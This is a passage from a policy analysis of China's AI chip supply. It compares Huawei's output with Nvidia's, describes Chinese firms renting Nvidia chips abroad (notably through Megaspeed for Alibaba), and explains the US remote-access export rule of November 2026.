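| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 210,000 |
| Hygon | 83,000 | 150,000 |
| MetaX | 66,000 | 120,000 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 49,000 | 90,000 |
| Others | 133,000 | 240,000 |
| Total | 1,640,000 | 3,000,000 |

The result for Huawei nearly matches Epoch AI's estimate. Cambricon may do better than the table suggests, since DigiTimes expects it and Huawei to gain the most from Nvidia's absence. But the smaller companies also need HBM, and any they get from CXMT is unavailable to Huawei.

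### Huawei compared with Nvidia

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have about 1/25 of the total computing power of Nvidia's, equivalent to 880,000 H100s compared with 23 million. They expect Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, about four times as many as Huawei, and its average chip to be nearly seven times as powerful.

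The ratio depends on which memory one counts:

| Memory available to Huawei | Huawei's 2026 output (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 880,000 | 26 times |
| Chinese HBM and non-HBM memory | 500,000 | 46 times |
| Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | 190 times |

The gap is smaller for some kinds of inference. The 950DT does half as much arithmetic as an H100, but its memory is slightly faster. Measured by total memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Nvidia's lead over what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM falls from almost 200 times to 71 times. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its customers probably get less of their chips' theoretical performance.

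Epoch AI projects that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and Nvidia nearly 100 million, which would narrow Nvidia's lead to about 100 times. Memory supply would explain less of that lead than in 2026, and the chips themselves would explain more. Nvidia would have access to 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, but it would get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, up from 2.7 times.

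This projection understates Huawei's total future output because it leaves out smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR. Adding them would still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. In a scenario where Chinese memory production grows very fast, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, roughly 14 to 20 times its 2026 output but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

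At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei moved the training version of the Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. The company also admitted that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the chip is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory. Each one would therefore need as much memory as three of the smaller 950DTs. If memory remains scarce, Huawei would have a better chip sooner but may not be able to make many of them.

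Huawei's plans for after 2030 rely on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two or more layers of computing circuits. This would fit more transistors in the same area without EUV machines, and China can still import most of the equipment for bonding the layers. By 2031, Huawei aims to match the transistor density of 1.4-nanometre chips, which TSMC plans to mass-produce from 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

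Huawei will use LogicFolding in phones first. In Epoch AI's example, where 70% of phone dies work, about half of all two-layer phone chips would work if the factory stacked dies without testing them first. For dies of 800 square millimetres, the share would be about 1%, even before counting bonding failures. The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship chips with stacked and much denser layers in 2028, so Huawei could still be behind Nvidia even if it meets its target.

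### How domestic chips can take 90% of the market

TrendForce forecasts that Chinese products will take about 90% of China's AI chip market in 2026. This is compatible with Epoch AI's comparison, because market share does not measure the size of the market. Chinese makers sold 1.64 million of the 4 million AI chips in the 2025 figures, or 41%. If they had sold the same number while sales of foreign chips fell from 2.36 million to 180,000, their share would have risen to 90%, but Chinese customers would have received less than half as many chips.

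China's AI chip shipments may fall modestly in 2026. If Chinese makers ship 3 million chips and these are 90% of the market, the total is about 3.3 million, or 17% less than in 2025. Domestic production would then have grown quickly without fully replacing the lost Nvidia chips. The comparison is approximate, since TrendForce's forecasts cover high-end chips and the 2025 figures seem to be broader. The 2025 figures include 2.2 million Nvidia chips, far more than the H20s and smuggled chips that reached China that year, so many were probably weaker graphics cards.

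If Huawei still accounts for a little over three quarters of Chinese AI chip production, Chinese makers will together produce computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s in 2026. Counting foreign chips as a tenth of the Chinese market brings the total to roughly 1.3 million, less than 6% of Nvidia's worldwide output.

The 90% forecast could also turn out to be too high. TrendForce made it before ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards from Nvidia in October. If a million of them arrived by the end of the year and counted as AI chips, the Chinese share would be about 70%. The forecast also covers only sales inside China, so it leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. By Zakaria's count, those rented chips provide more computing power than all Chinese-made chips combined.

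## Renting chips in foreign data centres

Renting is the largest of the four routes in Zakaria's count, and it was mostly legal until November 2026. The Chinese customer pays a foreign company to use chips in a country such as Malaysia, and the customer's engineers log in from Beijing or Hangzhou. In some of the largest deals, the customer has also paid for much of the hardware in advance.

### How a rental works

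One of ByteDance's deals in Malaysia shows the usual division of roles. A local operator, Aolani Cloud, is to own and run 500 racks of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, a total of 36,000 worth about $2.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The server maker Aivres supplies the racks, and ByteDance rents them. Nvidia said it had no objection.

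Companies that rent out chips often lease space in someone else's data centre. In May 2025 Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented chips to Alibaba, agreed to lease 96 megawatts of capacity from YTL, a Malaysian data centre operator. The seven-year lease was worth $897 million and required a $300 million bank guarantee, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters report on the company's internal records. The lease works out to about $1.3 million per megawatt per year. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 0.14 megawatts, so its space costs less than $200,000 a year. The rack itself costs more than $3 million, so paying for the chips is the hard part of setting up a rental.

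The customer also has to get its training data to the chips. In March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of data on 60 hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, and colleagues had started preparing eight weeks before the flight, according to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026). Sending the data over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about a week, or two and a half months at a tenth of that speed. Chinese companies later switched to working remotely with data centres in Southeast Asia and the Nordic countries.

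Getting the trained model out is much easier. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) and whatever else the software needs to resume after a failure. The weights in the last checkpoint are the finished model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. The customer can download that in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, then run the model on other chips, including chips in China.

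Several parties can cut off a customer's access to rented chips. The owner of the chips can close the customer's accounts, and the operator of the building can end the lease. Nvidia can refuse to sell to the owner, and a government can put pressure on any of them. A customer that is cut off keeps any model it has already downloaded, but it can no longer train on the rented chips or use them to serve its users.

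### What was lawful before November 2026

Whether an arrangement was lawful depended mainly on who owned the chips.

| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Legal position before 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity from a large US cloud company | The US company | Lawful |
| Dedicated cluster for one Chinese tenant | A Southeast Asian company | Lawful if neither the owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China |
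| Chinese company's own data centre abroad | Its foreign subsidiary | Chips needed a licence, but there was a gap in enforcement from May 2025 |

Large American cloud companies serve many customers from the same data centres, so outsiders can hardly tell how much of the capacity Chinese companies use. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought access to restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

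The owner of a dedicated cluster buys the chips with a particular tenant in mind. According to TechSpot, a data centre executive in Singapore told the Financial Times that this arrangement was "an obvious choice" for Chinese companies that wanted the best hardware and had to comply with the export rules. The owners can be small compared with the deals they sign. Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware when it planned the $2.5 billion cluster for ByteDance, and it was unclear who would fund the expansion.

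Chinese companies also build their own data centres abroad. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data centre operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. US export law did not prohibit them from owning these data centres, but under the 2023 revision, suppliers needed a licence to provide their foreign subsidiaries with advanced chips.

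That requirement became uncertain in May 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed it into a worldwide licence requirement, which BIS then said it would not enforce. An exporter could therefore argue that it no longer needed a licence to sell to, for example, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary. BIS did not address this gap until 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance that the licence requirement covered such subsidiaries. The number of chips these subsidiaries bought in the intervening year is unknown.

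### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Megaspeed is the best-documented example of a dedicated cluster, and it shows how hard it can be to tell who controls the chips. The company began in 2015 as 7Road International and was renamed in March 2023. Nvidia made it an official cloud partner that November, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), another Reuters report. From 2023 to November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, more than half of them Blackwells, according to Thairath Online, which cites Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. These imports amount to at least 240,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of Zakaria's central estimate for all remote access.

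Reuters found 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 in Megaspeed's records, worth $13.3 billion in total. The total overstates the company's business because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. Reuters could not establish which deals went through. The records contain no end users' names and no evidence that any hardware reached China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

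Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears repeatedly as a customer. Two of its agreements correspond closely to Megaspeed's purchases from Aivres:

| What Megaspeed ordered from Aivres | What Apex agreed to rent |
|---|---|
| 2,248 H200 servers for $547 million | 2,248 "computing modules" for $445 million |
| 249 GB300 systems for $804 million, plus $136 million of components | 44,820 petaflops for $1.1 billion |

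The numbers in the first row are identical. In the second row, 44,820 petaflops divided by 249 systems is exactly 180 petaflops per system, which is the 16-bit speed of a GB300 rack (72 chips at 2.5 petaflops each). Megaspeed therefore seems to have bought this hardware specifically for Alibaba.

Alibaba also seems to have paid for much of the hardware before it could use it. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440 systems, or about $3.45 million per system in each case. The deposits were roughly equal to the full price of the racks, since Megaspeed agreed in July to pay $3.2 million per GB300 rack, or $3.8 million with the extra components.

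Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies a total of about $4.2 billion in advance and took a claim on some of their assets as security. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged its entire business. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that such prepayments are common between data centre companies and their customers. Prepayments would also explain how a small operator can afford billions of dollars' worth of chips. The collateral only partly protected Alibaba. Speedmatrix had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2 billion) at the end of 2024, and most of an AI cloud company's assets are chips that lose value if it cannot rent them out.

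The arrangement could still be legal, because financing the chips does not make a tenant their owner. A more serious question is whether Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, in which case its suppliers would have needed a licence. Grunewald notes that New York Times reporters found two employees at its Singapore office in 2025 and heard that most of its directors were based in China. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that journalists who visited the office that October saw no signs of activity. Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive until 2025, transferred her ownership to another Singaporean company, Swiftdata, in late 2023. C4ADS uses Megaspeed as an example of opaque corporate ownership. This evidence justifies an investigation, but a Singaporean company can have Chinese directors and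 customers without having its headquarters in China.

The US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Singapore followed in February 2025, over possible false declarations when the company bought servers. In June 2025 officials from both countries inspected the company in Singapore, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. Megaspeed's order for 249 GB300 systems is dated a month later. It could do so because it was buying from Aivres rather than directly from Nvidia, but it is unclear whether Aivres delivered the systems. Nvidia now says it does not plan to sell to Aivres either.

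In late 2025, Nvidia audited the chips at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them but not the other 50,000. According to Grunewald, two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia told US officials it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said, based on visits to more of Megaspeed's warehouses, that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Jensen Huang went further and said Nvidia had "counted every one". Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

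Megaspeed may have had an innocent reason for keeping scarce chips in a warehouse. In August 2025 it was negotiating for a 100-megawatt data centre that would open in two phases during 2026, so it may have bought chips before it had anywhere to run them. But Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the warehouses. Nvidia also has a strong interest in an innocent explanation, since it chose Megaspeed as a partner. An independently checked list of serial numbers and locations would be far more convincing than either statement.

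The case returned to the news in autumn 2026 after reports that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies this. On 23 November the US put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and Megaspeed's Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on the Entity List, which bars companies from sending them American goods and technology without a licence. The US cited a "significant risk" that the listed companies would divert advanced chips. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

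### Chinese companies' capacity by country

Press reports and the Megaspeed records give the sizes of several deals. In the table, a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents and an H200 counts as one.

| Company | Location | Provider | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Malaysia | Aolani | 36,000 Blackwells, planned | 90,000 |
| ByteDance | Indonesia | Unknown | Over 7,000 B200s, considered | 17,500 |
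| Alibaba | Mainly Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia | Megaspeed | Up to 117,000, mostly Blackwells | 265,000 |
| Tencent | Japan | Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 |
| Moonshot | Indonesia | Unknown | Perhaps 1,900 B300s, cancelled | 4,700 |

ByteDance has rented H100s from Aolani in Malaysia since February 2025. It is also the customer for Oracle's cluster in Johor. The table leaves out both because their sizes are not public.

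The figure of 117,000 chips for Alibaba is a maximum. It adds up the 615 and 440 systems with deposits, the 249 GB300 racks, the 2,248 H200 servers and an Indonesian project with 625 systems. It assumes that each expensive system is a rack of 72 chips and each cheaper one a server with eight. If the two deposits partly cover the same racks, or Megaspeed never delivered some of them, the true number is lower. Still, the figure is 86% of the chips Megaspeed is known to have imported, which suggests that Alibaba was by far its largest customer.

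Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for its chips in Japan, or $80,000 per chip. At that price, Moonshot's planned $150 million lease in Indonesia would have covered about 1,900 chips. Moonshot dropped the lease because of the November 2026 rule on remote access, according to Huxiu.

Without Moonshot, the deals add up to about 410,000 H100-equivalents. That is only 40% of Zakaria's estimate for remote access, even if every deal went ahead as planned. The rest has to come from deals of unknown size, such as Oracle's, and from unreported deals.

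One campus could account for much of the difference. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that a data centre in Johor holds 584,000 H100-equivalents, mostly in Nvidia H100 and B300 chips. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips. If Chinese customers used the whole campus and none of it overlapped with the table, the total would be almost 1 million H100-equivalents. Both assumptions are doubtful, because the campus may serve other customers and some of the deals in the table may be for chips there.

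### How much Chinese companies rent

There are three main estimates of the total:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Zakaria, spring 2026 | 1.03 million (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) | Known projects, adjusted for undiscovered deals |
| Cassia King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million, probably near the low end | Reported rentals for the minimum, rentable capacity for the maximum |
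| Institute for Progress (IFP), October 2026 | 1 million in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027 | Forecast covering every route |

King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* is the source of the wide range mentioned earlier. American AI labs use about 5 million of the cloud providers' 16 million H100-equivalents. After looking more closely at chips whose buyers Epoch AI does not identify, King reduces the remaining 11 million to about 9 million available to rent.

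King thinks the true figure is probably around 670,000, the sum of what journalists have reported. That would be 7% of the rentable capacity, compared with 11% for Zakaria's figure. The true figure is probably somewhat above King's minimum, because cloud companies don't publish their customer lists and journalists cannot have found every deal.

King calculates that even 670,000 H100-equivalents would raise China's computing power by over 60%. This implies a baseline of about 1.1 million, close to what Chinese companies lawfully own in Epoch AI's original data. Measured against Zakaria's figure of 1.82 million, which covers all chips inside China, including smuggled ones, the increase would be 37%.

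The October figures come from an IFP study that the South China Morning Post covered and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) summarised. IFP expected the computing power available to China to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. The rented share would rise from 22% to 32%, and renting would provide 43% of the growth. IFP made this forecast before the November rule, so it is best read as an estimate of what Chinese companies would have rented without the rule.

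IFP and Zakaria both estimate about 1 million rented H100-equivalents, although IFP's total for China is much higher. Huxiu also cites an estimate of 1 million, with about 75% in Southeast Asia. This agreement is weak evidence for the figure, because the later estimates may be based on Zakaria's.

Electricity offers a rough independent check. Epoch AI estimates that the DayOne campus has 473 megawatts of power for its computers, with about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, 750,000 H100-equivalents in Southeast Asia would need about 610 megawatts. Huxiu estimates that computers in all of Johor's data centres used 900 megawatts in 2025, up from 10 in 2021. An estimate of 1 million is therefore physically plausible, especially since Johor's data centres kept growing in 2026 and the region has others outside Johor. If 75% of IFP's 2.8 million were also in Southeast Asia, they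 would need about 1,700 megawatts, or somewhat less with more efficient chips.

### The limits of renting

Renting chips in a foreign data centre can be cheaper for Chinese companies than buying them, even though rents have risen. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At the March price, renting an H100 costs about $20,600 a year, so 20 months' rent exceeds the chip's launch price of $34,000. Chinese companies cannot buy at that price. On the mainland, an H200 in a server cost about 750,000 yuan (roughly $110,000) in October 2026, which is more than five years' rent for an H100.

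The customer may also have to wait. By early 2026, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip, and existing customers were keeping theirs. Large tenants therefore have to commit early and for long periods. Megaspeed ordered its GB300 racks in July 2025, and Apex's corresponding agreement set a delivery deadline of 28 February 2026, seven months later. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment. This secures their supply but ties them to hardware that will be old by the end of the contract. Chinese developers are already looking for ways to rent Nvidia's next generation of chips, though cost, complexity and regulation will probably limit how much they get, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*.

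Chinese law restricts how a company can use chips abroad. Under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in March 2024, a company generally needs to pass a government security assessment before it sends the personal information of more than a million people out of the country in a year. Public text and code are much easier to export. ByteDance can therefore train a model in Malaysia on material from the web, but it would have more trouble using conversations from its chatbot Doubao, which has over 200 million daily users. It would have the same trouble answering those users from Malaysia, because their questions may contain personal information.

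Distance matters much less. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Johor, and a signal takes at least 45 milliseconds to make the round trip through optical fibre. Few users would notice that delay in an answer that takes several seconds to write.

The greatest weakness of renting is that foreign companies and governments can end it. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed from its buildings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. The day after the US blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex, reports emerged that Malaysian data centres were being advised not to host, lease space to or serve seven blacklisted companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the same day that his country did not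 want companies to use it to get around US export controls.

*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia was also requiring its overseas cloud partners to get 51% of their business from non-Chinese customers. A company that exists mainly to serve one Chinese tenant could meet this quota only by finding other customers for half its capacity. The quota would affect such dedicated clusters far more than the large American clouds, which have plenty of other customers.

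Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. This leaves the companies' best chips in places where Washington can put pressure on the chips' owners, the data centres' landlords and the local governments.

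## The November 2026 US rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 758 H100s provide. The rule also requires a licence for most shipments of these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever uses them. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia and Tencent's in Japan are both far above the 758-H100 threshold.

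### Earlier attempts to restrict renting

Export law covers goods, software and technology that leave a country or change hands, and none of them do when an engineer in Beijing logs in to a server in Johor. BIS confirmed this interpretation in 2009 and 2014.

Using a data centre's chips remotely is not an export, but sending a trained model's weights abroad can be. The Biden administration tried to control such transfers with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule covered the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. A cloud company that helped a customer export such a model without a licence could be liable for aiding and abetting the violation. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls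 on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), providers were supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, and to apply for a licence if the export required one. Even if fully enforced, the control would have done little about DeepSeek or Moonshot, because they publish their weights.

The AI Diffusion Rule would also have capped the computing power that most countries could import at 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources* explains that chips exported under an ordinary licence would count against the host country's allocation, while an approved data centre company would get a separate allocation. The caps would have limited the supply of chips that Chinese companies could rent in a country like Malaysia, but would not have restricted the renting itself.

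Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally repealed most of it, including the control on weights.

Congress has been working on a more direct solution. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would treat some forms of remote access as exports that need a licence, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. BIS could then regulate that access without needing a shipment to attach conditions to. The bill went to the Senate, and on 4 December Nanos and colleagues still listed it among upcoming legislation.

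The Commerce Department meanwhile prepared a rule under its existing powers. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that finishing it could help the department answer its critics. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS still has to interpret the rule, decide on licences and enforce it.

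### What needs a licence

The rule gets around the legal problem by restricting chip sales according to how the buyer will use the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge", at the time of the sale, that the chips will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to a significant volume of computing power. Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself, so *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position but not entirely abandoned it.

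In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a court or regulator can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignores facts or avoids learning them. So a server maker can't protect itself by never asking who will use a $2.5 billion cluster. But a supplier that asks, gets a plausible false answer and sees no warning signs has probably not broken this part of the rule.

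A data centre could also buy chips for local customers and find a Chinese tenant later. The rule covers this because export law can treat a new use of an item within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nobody moves it. The owner or operator needs a licence before going over the limit. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including a company that took no part in the original export.

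Foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts are normally exempt from US export law. The rule also bars a company from using this exemption for a foreign-made server containing controlled chips if it knows the server is going to a data centre that the rule covers.

BIS will review applications case by case, so a Japanese cloud company that wants to rent Blackwell chips to a Chinese company will get an individual decision. On paper, that is more lenient than the policy on direct sales, where BIS presumes it will refuse if the same customer wants the chips for its own data centre. The rule could therefore end most large rentals or allow many of them, depending on which licences BIS grants.

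This part of the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a shop or social media company shows its users, from the licence requirement because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption matters most to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system.

### How many chips the limit allows

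A significant volume of computing power means more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | About 57,000 | About 211 |

The B300's TPP figure is twice the minimum that the Institute for Progress's comparison implies for the B30A, so the number of B300s needed to exceed the limit may be slightly lower. A B300 counts as 3.6 H100s under the law but only 2.5 in H100-equivalents, because the law uses whichever bit length gives the highest TPP and the B300 is especially fast at 4 bits, while H100-equivalents use 8-bit speed. Three racks of 72 B300s each would exceed the limit and cost about $10 million to $11 million at the prices Megaspeed agreed to pay.

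The next table compares the limit with some actual clusters, counting Blackwell chips as B200s. It includes DeepSeek's own chips in China for scale, although the rule does not apply to them.

| Cluster | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, for training V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 83 million | 6.9 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
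| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 Blackwells | 1.3 billion | 108 |
| A large training cluster | 100,000 B200s | 3.6 billion | 300 |

The deal by INF Tech, a much smaller Chinese company than Tencent, is also well over the limit, based on the size Introl reports.

Under the limit, a Chinese company can still rent enough chips to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which was among the best in the world at the end of 2024, without anyone needing a licence. DeepSeek trained V3 in a little under two months. The same training would take about five months on 757 H100s and cost about $6.5 million at the March 2026 rental price. The company could not train a model that needs 100,000 B200s this way, because the job would take 300 times as long.

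The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres" to stop customers from staying under the limit by renting a little capacity in many places. Morrison Foerster describe these as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Sites used together to train a large model would almost certainly count as linked, because their chips have to keep exchanging results.

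Inference is easier to split across sites. Tencent could match its 15,000 B200s in Japan with 333 chips at each of 46 unconnected data centres. But moving users' requests from a busy site to a quiet one would risk the sites being counted as linked, and Tencent would need dozens of contracts. This would be burdensome for a company of Tencent's size, but a start-up that needs only 1,000 chips could manage with four sites.

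### Rentals that began before the rule

Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests that BIS doubts whether it can punish a data centre simply for continuing to operate without a licence. BIS has authority over exports and transfers, and if the chips were lawfully delivered and their use hasn't changed, there may be no new transfer to restrict. It can still refuse to let the owner have more chips.

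How much that threat matters depends on the owner's plans. A cloud company that buys new Nvidia chips every year needs to keep its access to them. A company that bought one cluster for one Chinese tenant might prefer to keep renting it out until the chips are obsolete. Such rentals could last five to seven years, the length of the Southeast Asian contracts that the Carnegie Endowment describes.

The chips that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries bought during the enforcement gap of 2025 and 2026 are a separate problem. Suppliers may have exported hundreds of thousands of them, according to an industry source's estimate in investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026). Even 200,000 H100s would equal a fifth of Zakaria's central estimate for all remote access. BIS closed the gap in May but did not order anyone to switch these chips off. CM Trade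 Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains that genuine data centre operators could keep using and servicing them "until further notice".

The November rule seems to treat older rentals more strictly in general. Morrison Foerster says it makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access in the past. Even operators that stop providing this access now could be affected, because banks and suppliers may avoid a company that BIS could accuse of an earlier violation. The firm suggests that affected companies consider raising their concerns with BIS, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS could therefore revise the rule before the 90 days run out, but it doesn't have to.

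### Licences for five more countries

The second part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for other countries of concern. Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

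This requirement applies to a Malaysian company that serves only Malaysian customers, and it has no 12 million TPP minimum. It targets smuggling as much as renting. Under the old rules, a company in Kuala Lumpur could buy servers without a licence and then smuggle them to China. Now BIS can review the buyer before the servers leave the factory.

Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan says happens monthly. This gives American cloud companies in Southeast Asia an advantage over local ones such as Aolani, which must now wait for a licence. The exemption covers only the licence requirement based on the chips' destination. Oracle can get chips for a data centre in Johor without a country licence, but its supplier still needs a licence if the supplier knows that Oracle will rent ByteDance more than the limit.

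Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have 30 days of conditional protection, which apparently does not cover servers that were on order but still at the factory.

### The first two weeks

Suppliers responded quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in Chosun Biz, a South Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia has told the companies that build its AI servers to stop shipping the servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro are reportedly holding back servers that customers in the region had already ordered. According to the same article, some data centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and lenders have paused financing for such data centres.

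SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business as delayed or cancelled. At the price per chip in Tencent's Japanese contract, that would pay for about 157,000 B200s, or 390,000 H100-equivalents. This is more than a third of Zakaria's estimate for remote access. The comparison is rough because contracts differ in length and in what they include. Delayed contracts may also go ahead once the supplier has a licence.

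Some of the disruption probably has other causes. Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before BIS released the rule, and on 23 November the US blacklisted Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. A bank lending to a Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant had good reason to reconsider even without the new licence requirements.

The halt in shipments and the trouble with loans affect different amounts of computing power. Undelivered servers reduce future capacity, but Chinese companies can keep using the chips they already rent until at least February, unless the owner ends the contract early. If an operator sells its chips to an American cloud company, a Chinese customer could in principle rent some of them again, up to the limit or under a licence. The effect on how much computing power Chinese companies use may therefore be much smaller in 2026 than the early reports suggest,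 and larger in 2027.

### Finding out who uses the chips

BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to check their customers thoroughly, including for indirect Chinese ownership or control. These checks should catch a customer like Apex, because a supplier can easily learn that Alibaba owns it. They are less likely to catch a company with nominee owners, or a customer that quietly lets a Chinese company use its account. Megaspeed's internal records omitted the end users' names for billions of dollars of transactions.

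BIS requires a list of remote users for H200 sales to China (Federal Register, 2026). This at least gives it names to check, but the list's accuracy depends on the buyer's honesty. Cloud companies can see how many chips each account uses, so requiring them to report large customers directly to BIS would produce better evidence than asking chip suppliers to predict who the customers will be.

The exemption for recommendation systems is even harder to check. ByteDance can use the same Nvidia chips to recommend videos and to train a language model, and cloud companies don't normally inspect their customers' programs. ByteDance could honestly say a cluster is for recommending videos when it signs the contract, then start training language models on it later. That change of use would need a licence, but the requirement could be enforced only if someone noticed the change.

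### Data centres outside the five countries

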